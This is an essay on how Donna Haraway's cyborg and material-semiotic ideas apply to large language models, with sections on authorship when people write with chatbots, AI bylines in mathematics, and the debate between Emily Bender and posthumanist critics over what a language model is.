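# Reading large language models and AI agents through Donna Haraway's cyborg

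## What did Haraway mean by the cyborg and by "material-semiotic"?

Donna Haraway's cyborg is a hybrid of machine and organism, and an ironic political figure for people and things that do not fit the division between human and machine. Haraway, an American biologist, historian of science and feminist theorist, introduced it in a 1985 essay on feminism, work and military computing. In a 1988 essay, she added the "material-semiotic" actor. Material-semiotic analysis treats physical things and meanings as produced together, so an account of one has to include the other. Scholars, artists and essayists now apply both ideas to chatbots, to text that people write with chatbots, and to AI agents. Neither essay was about such systems, and how well the ideas apply to them depends on what Haraway wanted the ideas to do.

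Haraway took her doctorate in biology at Yale in 1972, according to *Donna Haraway*, a staff biography from The European Graduate School. In *A Giant Bumptious Litter* (2019), an interview with the technology magazine Logic, she recalled studying how metaphors shape what biologists do in the laboratory. She came to think that laboratory organisms are "made but not made up", a phrase that already contains much of her later philosophy. Biologists choose the stain, the category and the measurement, but what they study still behaves in ways they cannot dictate. In 1980 she moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, to teach feminist theory. Her influence extends well beyond philosophy. Pérez-Lanzac (2026), in *Donna Haraway, philosopher*, credits her with supervising more than sixty doctoral dissertations and inspiring dozens of artists.

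### The manifesto of 1985

In the interview *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006), Haraway told the sociologist Nicholas Gane that after Ronald Reagan's election, the journal *Socialist Review* asked several writers for five pages each on where socialist feminism should go next. Her piece grew to forty-three pages and came out in the spring of 1985 as "A Manifesto for Cyborgs". She revised it for a book in 1991, and the University of Minnesota Press reprinted it as *A Cyborg Manifesto* (2016).

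Computing in those years was closely tied to war. Haraway notes that "command-control-communication-intelligence", the military's formula for running a war through information systems, took $84 billion of the 1984 US defence budget. Much of the left had concluded that high technology was entirely a means of domination. She traces that view from Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) to Carolyn Merchant's *The Death of Nature* (1980), and objects that such writers rallied resistance around an imagined organic body. To her this repeated the Eden story of a lost wholeness and a return to it. It also offered little to women whose lives were already shaped by electronics, such as the factory workers who assembled chips in Southeast Asia.

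Haraway chose a figure without an innocent origin. Her cyborg belongs to social reality as well as to fiction. She calls it the "illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", and of state socialism too, but adds that illegitimate children are often unfaithful to their origins. This is the essay's irony, by which she means holding incompatible things together because both are true, without resolving them into a higher synthesis. A cyborg world can be seen as the last stage of a grid of control over the planet, or as a world in which people no longer fear their kinship with animals and machines. She wants readers to hold both views at once, because each reveals dangers and possibilities that the other hides. Reading the cyborg only as a celebration of human–machine fusion, or only as a warning, leaves out one of these views.

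The argument proper starts from three boundaries that, in her view, had already broken down in American scientific culture:

- **Human and animal.** Language, tool use, social behaviour and mental events no longer mark a convincing line, and biology has worn the difference down to a faint trace.
- **Organism and machine.** Older machines did not move, design or govern themselves. Late twentieth-century machines blur the contrast between what develops by itself and what someone designs from outside. "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert," she writes.
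- **Physical and non-physical.** Microelectronic devices are everywhere and nearly invisible, and they seem to consist of nothing but signals. The people who make them, or who lose their jobs to them, are solid enough, and she mentions the human pain in Detroit and Singapore.

Haraway told Gane that she meant her line about lively machines both playfully and as a serious claim about intelligent technologies. The line is easy to quote as a prophecy of AI, but she said it was also a complaint about the passivity of her political friends.

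The manifesto asserts these breakdowns more than it proves them. Its best support is that, after the Second World War, engineers and biologists began to describe their objects in the same vocabulary of codes, signals and feedback. They came to treat telephone networks, weapons systems and immune systems all as devices for processing information. Haraway concludes only that there is no fundamental separation of machine and organism "in our formal knowledge", and two things can share a description and still differ in most other respects. She acknowledged to Gane that the description of people as information systems is not exhaustive, although nobody can opt out of it. She also says that humans have always lived with tools, but that cyborgs in her sense depend on the modern concept of information and go back to the late nineteenth century at the earliest.

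The essay then turns to what Haraway calls the "informatics of domination", forms of power that work through information systems, networks and dispersed labour. She sets them out in a two-column chart, with older hierarchies on the left and their successors on the right. Perfection gives way to optimization, labour to robotics, and mind to artificial intelligence. Her argument is roughly that once a science translates some part of the world into code, managers can measure its flow, take it apart, recombine it and exchange it for something else. Control then depends less on a thing's inner nature than on its interfaces with other things. This is why Haraway is suspicious of any universal code and describes cyborg politics as a struggle against "perfect communication".

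Work is her main example. She borrows the term "homework economy" from Richard Gordon for a labour market in which all kinds of jobs take on the insecurity once typical of women's jobs. Employers can treat such workers as a reserve, call on them at odd hours and move the work elsewhere. She says new communications technology made this economy possible but did not cause it; the causes lie in relations among people. With this distinction she avoids technological determinism. It is also why the entry "mind > artificial intelligence" should not be read as a forecast of chatbots. Elsewhere she couples artificial intelligence with "decision procedures", and her concern is with institutions that replace personal judgement with formal procedure.

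Near the end, Haraway writes that in the relation between human and machine it is "not clear who makes and who is made", the sentence that later writers on AI find most useful. It follows a list of paired terms (maker and made, active and passive, agent and resource) that she thinks have long been used to justify the rule of one group over another. She is criticizing the habit of sorting the world into makers and material. She does not argue that a machine is an author or has purposes, or conclude that people may disown what machines do. In a passage that Gane read back to her, she had written that people can be responsible for machines and that "we are responsible for boundaries". A few years later, in an essay on the game of cat's cradle, Haraway (1994) said more bluntly that boundary crossing "in itself" is not very interesting. She was interested in which forms of life survive and flourish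 where the boundaries have collapsed.

Readers often classify these ideas as posthumanism, a family of theories that reject the self-contained, rational human as the standard for thought, agency or value. Haraway also rejects that standard, but she dislikes the label. By 2006 she had stopped using "posthuman" because, she told Gane, enthusiasts for technological enhancement could appropriate it too easily.

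### Situated knowledges and the example of the poem

When Haraway reread the manifesto for Gane, she was least satisfied with the third boundary. She had been trying to translate the old division of mind and body, and that attempt led to the term "material-semiotic". She told Gane that the virtual is not immaterial. It requires mines, factories, investment and migrant labour.

Haraway (1988) gives the fuller account in *Situated Knowledges*, which began as a commentary on a book by the philosopher Sandra Harding. Feminist critics of science at the time faced a choice. They could hold that all scientific knowledge is a move in a struggle for power, but then they had no grounds for calling any account false, even a sexist one. Or they could defend objectivity and risk accepting the authority that scientists had claimed for themselves. Haraway wanted to recognize that every claim to knowledge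 is historically contingent while keeping "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

Her way out is to attack one picture of objectivity, which she calls the god trick, the pretence of seeing everything from no particular place. Her example is a volume celebrating the centenary of the National Geographic Society, which printed colour "snapshots" of the outer planets as if readers were looking straight at them. Technicians had reassembled the pictures from digital signals and enhanced the colours. The pictures are not fakes, and a reader who knows how the instruments work can learn a good deal from them. The illusion is that nobody and nothing stands between the eye and the planet. Every kind of vision, whether a dog's, an insect's or a spy satellite's, organizes a world in its own partial way. For Haraway, only a partial view that admits its position can be objective.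 This differs from relativism because a located observer can still be wrong and be held accountable for it.

Haraway holds that the knower has a location, and she asks her readers to picture the thing known as an actor, "not as a screen or a ground or a resource". To explain how it can be one, she borrows from Katie King, a theorist of writing technologies who had studied how poems become objects of literary value. King used the phrase "apparatus of literary production" for the meeting of art, business and technology from which literature emerges.

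A poem's writer works with a language's existing rhymes, idioms and double meanings, and cannot always control them. Editors, printers and teachers then help to settle which words belong to the poem and whether it counts as literature. If any of these were missing, the poem would be a different object or would not exist. Haraway, who is not discussing computers here, writes that language in a poem is an actor "independent of intentions and authors".

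Haraway's term "apparatus of bodily production" extends King's idea from poems to the objects of science. It names the whole arrangement of people, tools, institutions and language through which an object of knowledge gets its boundaries. A material-semiotic actor is such an object considered as an active part of the arrangement, generating meanings as well as receiving them. "Objects are boundary projects," she writes, meaning that their edges form in interaction and can shift later. Logic gives an everyday example, in which scientists help to create what a cell is by seeing, measuring, naming and manipulating it, though the cell is still real.

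Haraway herself acknowledges that biology deals in facts, and that it is far from clear that anyone "produces" a body in the strong sense in which people produce a poem. She replies that she still believes in the kinship of poems and organisms, which is more a statement of conviction than an argument. Her better argument comes from primatology, where researchers, many of them women, had redescribed female primates, once seen as passive, as active and strategic. The case shows that a biological category can change with the people and methods that study it. It is harder to say whether the animals were actors in the change. One could answer for Haraway that the old account failed partly because the animals kept doing things it did not account for.

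In that answer, an "actor" is just something that makes a difference to the result and can surprise the people who study it. It need not intend or be aware of anything. Haraway calls agency a "clumsy" category, and her preferred image of the world is the coyote, the trickster of Native American stories from the Southwest, with whom people must deal without ever being in charge. She extends the term "actor" from human subjects, who can answer a researcher back, to all objects of knowledge, which works only if the term keeps this minimal meaning. Attributing purposes or responsibility to an actor requires a further argument.

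### Language models, and what Haraway has said about AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tune to answer people. A chatbot is an LLM packaged for conversation. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. None of these is literally a cyborg, because none has an organic part.

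The word "cyborg" could apply to the person who uses the model or to the wider system that includes both. Haraway's own usage allows either. In the manifesto she imagined a whole protest group, which campaigned against the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, as "a kind of cyborg society". Individuals can also be cyborgs without implants. In Laura Flanders and Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), the uncut recording of a January 2026 interview for public television, Haraway praised her new hearing aids but said that devices on or in the body were not mainly what she had meant. She meant that people have come to understand one another, and to operate on one another, as information systems, including through video calls. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot would seem to qualify, but so would almost anyone with a telephone,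 so the label does little to identify what is new about LLMs. Haraway herself told Logic in 2019 that cyborgs were "rather klutzy" and perhaps did not capture present digital life especially well. The Yale Review's *Donna Haraway’s Utopian Promise* complains that readers expected feminist cyborgs and got ChatGPT.

Haraway has said fairly little about AI itself, and most of it concerns costs and power. In November 2025 she accepted the Erasmus Prize, a Dutch award for the humanities, social sciences and arts, with a speech printed in Stichting Praemium Erasmianum's *Annual Report Erasmus Prize 2025* (2026). She said that AI data centres "remember and think for us (which us?)" at enormous ecological, social, monetary and spiritual cost. She also spoke of drones in Ukraine and a "cyborg arms race". In the same passage she affirmed "liberatory cyborg practices", referring to activists who were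 recovering scientific data that the US government had censored.

When Flanders asked what a new manifesto would contain, Haraway replied that it would have to deal with the "open AI world". The transcripts of the recording by Laura Flanders and Friends leave it unclear whether she meant the company OpenAI or a world full of AI. She said she would write at length about the energy that the cloud consumes and the destruction that lithium mining causes, and would also cover drone warfare. The edited broadcast includes a further remark on what happens to the land when companies build data centres and the power plants to run them. She then turned immediately to Lynn Randolph's 1989 painting *Cyborg*, as a reminder that cyborg worlds are also "vital" and "our responsibility". This keeps the double vision of her 1985 manifesto. Earlier in the uncut conversation, when Flanders described friends who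 were either terrified of generative AI or thrilled by it, Haraway called herself "a both and sort of girl" and went on to talk about the history of ecology. She did not explain how a language model works or what its output is.

Haraway said in her answer that a new manifesto would discuss "monocultures of the mind", a flattening of thought into instrumental thinking. To explain the phrase, she cited Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who wrote about the Nazis and the banality of evil, on how competence turns into obedience. Her example was the Trump administration's replacement of professionals with functionaries. She mentioned algorithms only after Flanders prompted her, saying that databases and algorithms "give us this world rather than the world we need". In a monoculture, she said, "we're trained to repeat ourselves", and by "we" she meant people. Readers could also apply the phrase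 to chatbots that give millions of people the same bland prose, but a theory of what chatbots write goes beyond what she said and needs evidence from the models.

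## Who is the author when a person writes with a chatbot?

In the 1985 manifesto, Haraway calls writing "pre-eminently the technology of cyborgs" and describes cyborg politics as a struggle for language and against "perfect communication", or "the one code that translates all meaning perfectly". She was thinking of people who write in languages that others imposed on them. One of her examples is the Chicana writer Cherríe Moraga, who splices English and Spanish, both languages of conquest, and uses them for her own ends.

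People who write with chatbots also work with words that came from elsewhere, and readers of Haraway have drawn opposite conclusions about this. Some think co-writing carries out her programme because it does away with the author as the sole origin of a text. Meghan O'Gieblyn, writing in The Yale Review in June 2026, thinks chatbots are what Haraway was fighting. She argues that developers design LLMs to make communication efficient, and that the resulting tools offer templates that "distill the statistical mean of conventional wisdom". This cleans the channels of information that Haraway's politics called for polluting.

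Both conclusions could be true. A text can have no single author and still be bland, like many committee reports. So a text does not necessarily resist anything just because a chatbot shared in writing it.

O'Gieblyn offers no measurements, and she goes too far when she says that machine learning is antithetical to creating new stories because it draws on historical data. In 2026 OpenAI researchers used a model to produce a new proof about the Erdős unit distance problem, an old question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. This suggests that a system that learns from old texts can produce new results, though a proof is not a story. Her complaint about chatbots' default prose has better support.

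### Who wrote the imitation of John Cayley?

In *Cyborg Authorship*, an essay for the journal electronic book review, Rettberg (2023) follows a short introduction with a piece he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write in the style of the digital poet and critic John Cayley. He labels the piece as machine-written and shows the prompt. The prompt already included the argument that chatbots threaten the language arts, that companies harvest people's words without permission, and that Google did something similar. It also asked for the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's idea of anamnesis, or recollection. GPT-4 added the metaphors of a tidal wave, a black hole and a Faustian bargain.

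When Rettberg showed Cayley the result, Cayley said that the core ideas were in the prompt and that ChatGPT had added filler around them. Rettberg compares the text to a college sophomore's assignment, although its explanation of anamnesis impressed him.

Because the prompt is published, a reader can see who did what. Rettberg chose the thesis and the references, and GPT-4 produced the sentences. Cayley's earlier work gave both of them something to imitate, and the training text came from many other writers, whose permission OpenAI had not asked. Rettberg describes ChatGPT as an environment where a human writer collaborates with a "nonconscious cognizer" and each side's words shape what comes next. This mutual influence also limits what the blandness proves. Rettberg had asked an early model for a blog post, and he observes that Cayley's own banal requests had drawn banal answers.

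### From many authors to none

In *ChatGPT*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023) make a detailed philosophical case for shared authorship. They cite Haraway only in passing, but they reach the conclusion her readers often want.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that a chatbot is more than a neutral instrument. People who draft with one think about which prompt to give it instead of thinking as they write the text, and this is likely to change how they understand writing. Language is not neutral either, because writers inherit words that they do not fully control, and those words influence what they can think and say. If no writer ever had complete authority over a text, a chatbot cannot take that authority away. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel infer that humans, language and technology are co-authors.

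Coeckelbergh and Gunkel then go further, drawing on two French theorists. Michel Foucault argued that the author is a historical invention, which modern societies attached to texts largely because they wanted someone to hold responsible. Ancient audiences of the *Iliad*, in Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's example, had no need to establish who Homer was. Foucault expected this function of the author to disappear as society changed. Roland Barthes, in "The Death of the Author", argued that a text's unity lies in its reader, not its origin. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel conclude that texts from LLMs have no identifiable human author. They think these texts still have meaning, because readers produce meaning by reading and it does not depend on a speaker's intent.

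If people invented authors in order to hold someone responsible, it is unclear who is responsible for a text without one. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel respond by drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics comes before any theory of what exists. On this view, responsibility begins as the ability to respond to others, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel include non-humans among those others. They would ask who decides what a chatbot may write, whose labour it depends on and whom the process excludes. They deny that anything goes, because communities still have to set standards together and keep renewing them.

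Those are good questions, but the argument that leads to them has a weak step, because language can influence a text without being one of its authors. Rettberg describes *Common Tongues*, a book in which Cayley and a collaborator, Howe, reproduced Samuel Beckett's *How It Is* word for word from phrases that a search engine had found in other people's writing, with a footnote for each source. The phrases were common property, but Beckett, not the people cited in the footnotes, put them in that order. Haraway calls language in a poem an "actor", which suits this case better than "co-author". If every influence counts as a co-author, then a dictionary is one as much as ChatGPT is, and the term no longer identifies anything new about chatbots.

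The account of responsibility is also hard to apply when something goes wrong. Suppose a journalist publishes a profile drafted by a chatbot, and it accuses a living person of a fraud that never happened. The victim needs to know who must retract it, and calling the text a hybrid performance does not settle that. A footnote in the paper points to a more useful idea, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues call a credit–blame asymmetry. People can deserve blame for text they generate with AI even where their claim to credit is doubtful. The journalist is at fault for not checking, but would have earned little praise if the draft had been accurate and elegant. Contributing to a text, getting credit for it and answering for it need not fall to the same party.

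Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, also starts from Barthes and Foucault, but he concludes that the author is the person who can answer for the text. He was responding to a dispute on Danish television, where the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told an entrepreneur who had used AI on his autobiography that he had not written the book himself. In Bjerre's view, AI does harm when it erodes a person's capacity to understand, evaluate and redirect the work.

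He supports this with a 2026 randomized trial of 70 clinicians, in which a second opinion from AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent while the doctors kept responsibility. The trial shows that people can take a machine's advice and still make the decision. It is weaker evidence about autobiography, which has no correct answer to check the text against. The writer has to judge whether a sentence expresses what he thinks, and the chatbot may already have influenced that judgement.

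### What writers report about themselves

Requarth (2026) warns in *Feels like thinking* that writers and scholars who use AI will insist that their ideas are their own, but may be unable to tell whether they are. If he is right, this is a problem for much of the work that applies Haraway to chatbots, because it consists of people describing their own writing.

In *Posthuman Creativity* (2024), Yan adapts "writing to it", a practice from the scholars Wyatt and Gale, to exchanges with ChatGPT. He extends Haraway's "apparatus of bodily production" to include the chatbot, and he treats both human and non-human agency as part of producing knowledge. Yan says he wants to reorient his thinking rather than discover something already present in experience. The experiment may well do that for him, but it cannot be evidence that agency is shared, because he assumes that it is.

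In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg*, Aal, Aal and colleagues (2025) use "c(ai)borg" to mean a human augmented by AI. Their method is autoethnography, in which researchers use their own recorded experience as data. Three of the seven authors contributed accounts, after long conversations about why they felt so differently about AI tools.

The first is an enthusiast who has tried one system after another since 2023. This author dictates fragments of thought, has AI shape them into drafts, and feels some guilt at speeding through tasks that others still do by hand. The second had to give a formal response to three conference presentations after seeing only brief summaries. ChatGPT produced a polished draft, the author made minor edits, and the audience was full of praise. The author felt guilty and thought that admitting ChatGPT's role could damage their reputation. The third, whose native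 language is Belarusian, relies on AI to meet the standards of English-language journals and finds that it removes nuances tied to a local context.

The accounts are more mixed than the abstract, which describes a transition from guilt to empowerment through skill and transparency. The first and third authors still feel guilty, and the second ends with open questions about when such use is acceptable.

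In a statement at the end of the paper, Aal and colleagues disclose that they used ChatGPT to rephrase and organize the accounts, and the translation program DeepL to translate German transcripts into English. They say that the original intent survived. But in autoethnography the wording is part of the evidence, and a reader cannot know whether the word "undeniable", used to describe the benefits, came from the enthusiast or from ChatGPT. The complaint about lost nuance also went through ChatGPT. Aal and colleagues deserve credit for the disclosure, since nobody could have raised this objection without it.

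The paper also changes the purpose of Haraway's figure. Aal and colleagues acknowledge that she was criticizing patriarchy, capitalism and militarism, and they ask who designs AI and who benefits from it. But most of their advice is for users, who should learn to write good prompts, check the output and be open about using AI. They recommend that institutions provide clear guidelines and spaces where people can admit to using it. None of this would change who owns the systems. They also insist that direction, intent and originality remain with the user, which brings back the self-contained author that the cyborg was meant to unsettle. *Humanism strikes back*, an article on posthumanism and generative AI, warns of this kind of reversal, in which posthumanist thinking can end up promoting technologies that revive human-centred ambitions.

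*Weaving tales of resilience* focuses more closely on the struggle over language. Its author made a found poem with ChatGPT and reflected on it as a way to "speak back" to the system and to the dominant voices it reproduces. She wants students to question and complicate what a chatbot gives them, treating a bland draft as material to work against.

Accounts like these can record what using a chatbot is like, including things that usage statistics would miss, such as the fear of admitting to it. They cannot show how much the chatbot contributed unless someone recorded where each idea came from. They also cannot show that the experience is typical, because their authors were willing to keep using the tools and to write about it.

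Research on people who write with AI suggests that it can improve a text while weakening the writer's attachment to it. Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025), in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, found that generative AI improved performance in creative writing but diminished the experience of doing it. Draxler and colleagues, whose work Aal and colleagues summarize, found that users of AI text tools neither claimed authorship of the result nor credited the AI, which left the text with no acknowledged author rather than joint ones. The users were more willing to acknowledge a human ghostwriter.

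Some research on work uses "cyborg" in a different sense from Haraway's, and the two are easy to confuse. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), a study of consultants using generative AI, uses the word for a way of working with the tool. Knowing how often consultants work that way would neither support nor undermine a political argument about who gains from the mixture of human and machine.

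Readers can't reliably tell who wrote a text either, although the evidence is anecdotal. In 2023 Rettberg found student essays by ChatGPT among the easiest forms of cheating to spot, and his programme had caught at least three students that semester. He could not know how many others had gone undetected. Three years and several generations of models later, O'Gieblyn writes that academic reviewers often struggle to tell human from machine prose and that detection software seems about as reliable as a coin toss. Prospect's podcast episode *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* discusses literary prizes awarded to apparently AI-generated stories. Even a perfect detector would not settle the question of authorship, because it could show that ChatGPT had worded the conference response but not whether the speaker understood it and could defend it.

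### Collaborators in the acknowledgements

Dee Matthews, an artist and doctoral researcher at Central Saint Martins in London, tries to credit AI while keeping the authorship. In *Disclosure and Dissolution*, Matthews (2026) takes from Haraway the view that agency is "always distributed and contested", and applies it to the paper itself in the acknowledgements. According to these, the ideas came out of a human's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Microsoft Word's AI and Grammarly helped with the editing, and an app Matthews had built with AI did the formatting. Matthews writes of having "debated with these AI entities as collaborators", but a few lines later calls the final work "the human authors own thoughts and words".

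This sentence makes more sense as a statement of adoption than as an account of where the paper came from. Read this way, it means that Matthews considered what the systems offered, kept what seemed right and now stands behind all of it. As an account of the paper's origin, it is hard to believe, because a collaborator that helped to form the ideas, and others that edited the sentences, would have left some trace in the thoughts or the words. The text also supports reading it as adoption, because it goes on to invoke "Meaningful Human Control", a principle meant to keep a person answerable, which comes from international debates about autonomous weapons.

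The acknowledgements describe people's contributions more precisely than Claude's. Ray Grewal, a course leader, prompted Matthews to go back to Alan Turing and to Margaret Boden, a theorist of creativity, and a fellow researcher proofread the penultimate draft. Readers can find Grewal's influence in the section on Boden and Turing. Claude has the grander title of collaborator, but readers can't tell what it contributed to any passage. They would have learned more from a sentence or two about which arguments changed during the conversations than they do from the title.

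### Bylines in mathematics

Mathematicians have had to settle such questions quickly. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Six per cent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These figures count disclosures, so part of the rise may come from mathematicians being more open about using AI.

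Quanta found that, of the two leading companies, Anthropic lists Claude as an author and OpenAI signs as a company. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected, defending this practice, after the blog named the researchers who prompted and checked the unit distance proof. He said that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people "at the end of the funnel". The post adds that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

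The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 2,600 people have signed, reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. It states that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result", and it asks mathematicians to make an active effort to find and credit the earlier work that a model drew on. Some mathematicians refused to sign because they would credit an AI system that had generated a valid proof. In reply, *Quick clarification on authorship* concedes that the rule is a political statement and does not follow from a universal concept of the author.

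Mathematics also challenges the argument from responsibility. When a computer has checked every step of a formal proof, readers no longer need an author's word that the steps are valid. Someone still has to acknowledge earlier results and vouch that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. The *Leiden Declaration* identifies the translation between the two as a difficulty. These duties justify having a responsible human on the paper, but not giving that human all the credit for finding the proof.

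Haraway's remark that "we are responsible for boundaries" supports the view that a byline is a decision with winners and losers, though none of these rules can be derived from her cyborg. Her question about who gains applies to each byline. "OpenAI" on a paper recognizes the engineers behind the model, but it presents their work as the company's achievement and leaves out the mathematicians whose publications the model learned from. "Claude" names the system that did much of the work, but it is also the name of a product that Anthropic sells. A list of human authors can credit the people who typed the prompts with something they could not have found. O'Gieblyn mentions contract workers who label training data for two dollars an hour, and none of these bylines credits them.

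Aal and colleagues describe a proposal by Khosrowi and colleagues to divide credit among users, AI systems, developers and the people who provided the data, according to what each contributed. This is the closest thing to a byline for everyone and everything involved. Nobody knows how to calculate those shares for an LLM, because millions of texts may have influenced a single sentence. Film credits avoid this problem by listing roles without percentages. A paper could do the same, and separately name the person accountable for its mistakes.

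## What does a material-semiotic reading say a language model is?

Whether Claude belongs in a byline depends partly on what a language model is. In the narrow technical sense, it is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. A material-semiotic reading also includes the chips and their power supply, the writers of the training text, the people who rate draft answers, the company's instructions, and the reader who takes the output as a reply. Those who favour this wider view usually argue against the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks the most important fact about a language model is what it lacks.

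### Bender's reasons for guarding the line

Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, set out Bender's argument at length before they attack it. Bender distinguishes the form of language from its meaning. Form is whatever people can see or hear, such as marks on a page, pixels or mouth movements. Meaning is the relation between that form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Listeners understand a speaker by connecting the words with things outside language, in the speaker's physical, social and mental world. A language model learns from form alone, so in Bender's view it has nothing to connect the words with.

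Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an octopus that taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and could eventually pass for one of the islanders, but it has never seen anything they write about. The example doesn't rule out an AI that understands meaning, because it concerns systems that are given only text. Many current models also learn from images and act through software tools, though it is debatable whether this gives them the connection Bender has in mind.

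She also argues that when we read fluent text, we habitually imagine a mind behind it, with beliefs, intentions and credibility. A chatbot has no such mind, she says, and companies encourage the mistake by making chatbots imitate people. She fears that this habit also lowers our view of one another. She calls the result dehumanization, which includes failing to see another person as fully human, acting on that failure, and being seen or treated that way. She says its causes include comparing brains to computers, ignoring the workers behind AI, and believing that a dataset can represent everyone. She wants to keep human and machine language distinct so that politics does not become technical calculation and nobody loses their rights.

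Bender's best-known phrase for a language model, "stochastic parrot", suggests a system that stitches together old text by probability. The phrase is now harder to defend than the argument that a model has no intent to communicate. A model that produces a new proof about unit distances does more than stitch together old text, but the proof doesn't show that the model meant to tell anyone anything. *Transforming Agency* (2024) also denies that LLMs are autonomous agents, but it warns against the parrot metaphor and prefers to call them language automata.

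### Replies from the posthumanists

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel compare Bender's argument with Plato's complaint that writing offers words without a living speaker who knows what they are about. The philosopher Jacques Derrida rejected the ranking of speech above writing, and they think his criticism applies to Bender's argument too. But Bender accepts that writing carries meaning when somebody meant something by it. She separates language with an intention behind it from language without one, so a letter and a speech can belong to the same category.

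Tobias Rees, another critic Celis Bueno and Markelj discuss, replies that her definition of meaning comes from ideas about language that emerged only in the early twentieth century. He thinks LLMs put into practice a rival theory, structuralism, in which language is a system of combinations that works independently of any speaker's intent. A definition's recent origin doesn't show that it is wrong, but structuralism helps explain how a system can do so much by learning relations among words.

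N. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic and one of the founders of posthumanist theory in English, goes further in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* and credits the models with cognition. She defines cognition by five abilities: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. In her view, plants meet this definition. A frog whose brain has been removed will still wipe acid off its belly, but she doesn't count it as cognitive because it makes the same movement every time and learns nothing. She counts LLMs as cognitive because they respond flexibly, anticipate how people will react, and learn from their training. They cannot sense the server farm they run on, so she says they sense a "conceptual environment", the representations they build from human texts.

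Hayles's argument depends heavily on that substitution. Her organisms need to sense their physical surroundings to stay alive, and a model has nothing comparable at stake in its training text. She acknowledges modifying the criteria, but a critic could say she changed them so that models would meet them.

In October 2024, she also tried ChatGPT 3.5, by then an old model, on Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet*, a story about a critic who searches for the secret of a novelist's work. In one session it gave the critic the novelist's name. In another it wrote an analysis of selfhood that would have earned a student an A. Hayles concludes that the model does more than guess the next word. But its task is to predict the next word, and doing that well may require an elaborate grasp of how words and ideas relate. Her result counts against the view that prediction must be shallow. It doesn't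 answer Bender's point about intent, and Hayles herself says that LLMs lack bodies, emotions and human selves. According to the description of Disintegrator's podcast episode *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026), she now also holds that LLMs do not speak natural language.

Picca (2025), in *Not Minds, but Signs*, avoids the question of cognition by treating LLMs as machines for recombining signs. If a user asks for Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence as a stand-up routine for teenagers, the request sets the genre, the model arranges the words, and the audience interprets them. Meaning arises from the interaction of all three. This describes the exchange well, and Bender could accept most of it, since people still supply the meaning.

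### Making the whole system the unit

Celis Bueno and Markelj think that people who praise or blame a model for its inner abilities are judging the wrong thing. They propose studying an LLM as a "control assemblage" whose parts include developers, moderators, users, datasets, graphics chips, cables, electricity and cooling water, all within markets and legal institutions. On their account, agency arises from the connections among these parts. Regulators would then have to address the social arrangements that produce and use LLMs as well as the technology.

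Their framework comes from the media theorist Erich Hörl, from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and from Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology. Haraway is not in their reference list, so the article is better evidence about posthumanism than about her. Like her, they worry that blurring the line between people and machines can serve a project of total control unless the theorist also accounts for unequal power.

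Their contrast with Bender is too sharp, though. She lists neglect of hidden labour among the causes of dehumanization, and they cite her 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others for the environmental costs of LLMs. Both sides recognize the workers and the power stations, but they disagree about whether people make meaning or the whole network does. Enlarging the unit of analysis doesn't settle that, just as a newspaper's dependence on reporters, presses and readers doesn't show that the printing press means what it prints.

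In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (Digital Society, 2025), Anna Puzio takes a similar approach with different theories. Her conceptual analysis draws on Actor-Network Theory, which traces how people and things act through their connections, and New Materialism, which treats matter as active. She distinguishes the material conditions in which people produce LLMs, the form the models take in our devices, and their effects on our bodies. This draws attention to human workers, big technology companies, and environmental and technological actors.

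This reading changes the ethical questions. Much of the debate is about whether an LLM has the properties an agent needs. Puzio asks how the many different agencies in a network combine, and she moves attention away from the individual user. A moderator's working conditions or a data centre's water supply then belong to the ethics of LLMs from the start. A sceptic about machine agency could still accept all these questions, because working conditions and water supplies matter whether or not the model is an agent.

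### From bias to position

Haraway's influence is more direct in *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes replacing "bias", the most common word for what is wrong with a model's output. Bias is a deviation from a standard. When software screens loan applications, the law can supply the standard, and an auditor can change an applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes. When someone asks a chatbot for a story or for advice about how to live, there is no decision to audit and no neutral answer to compare the output with. Researchers also often leave the standard unstated. The paper cites a review in which 82 per cent of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of bias.

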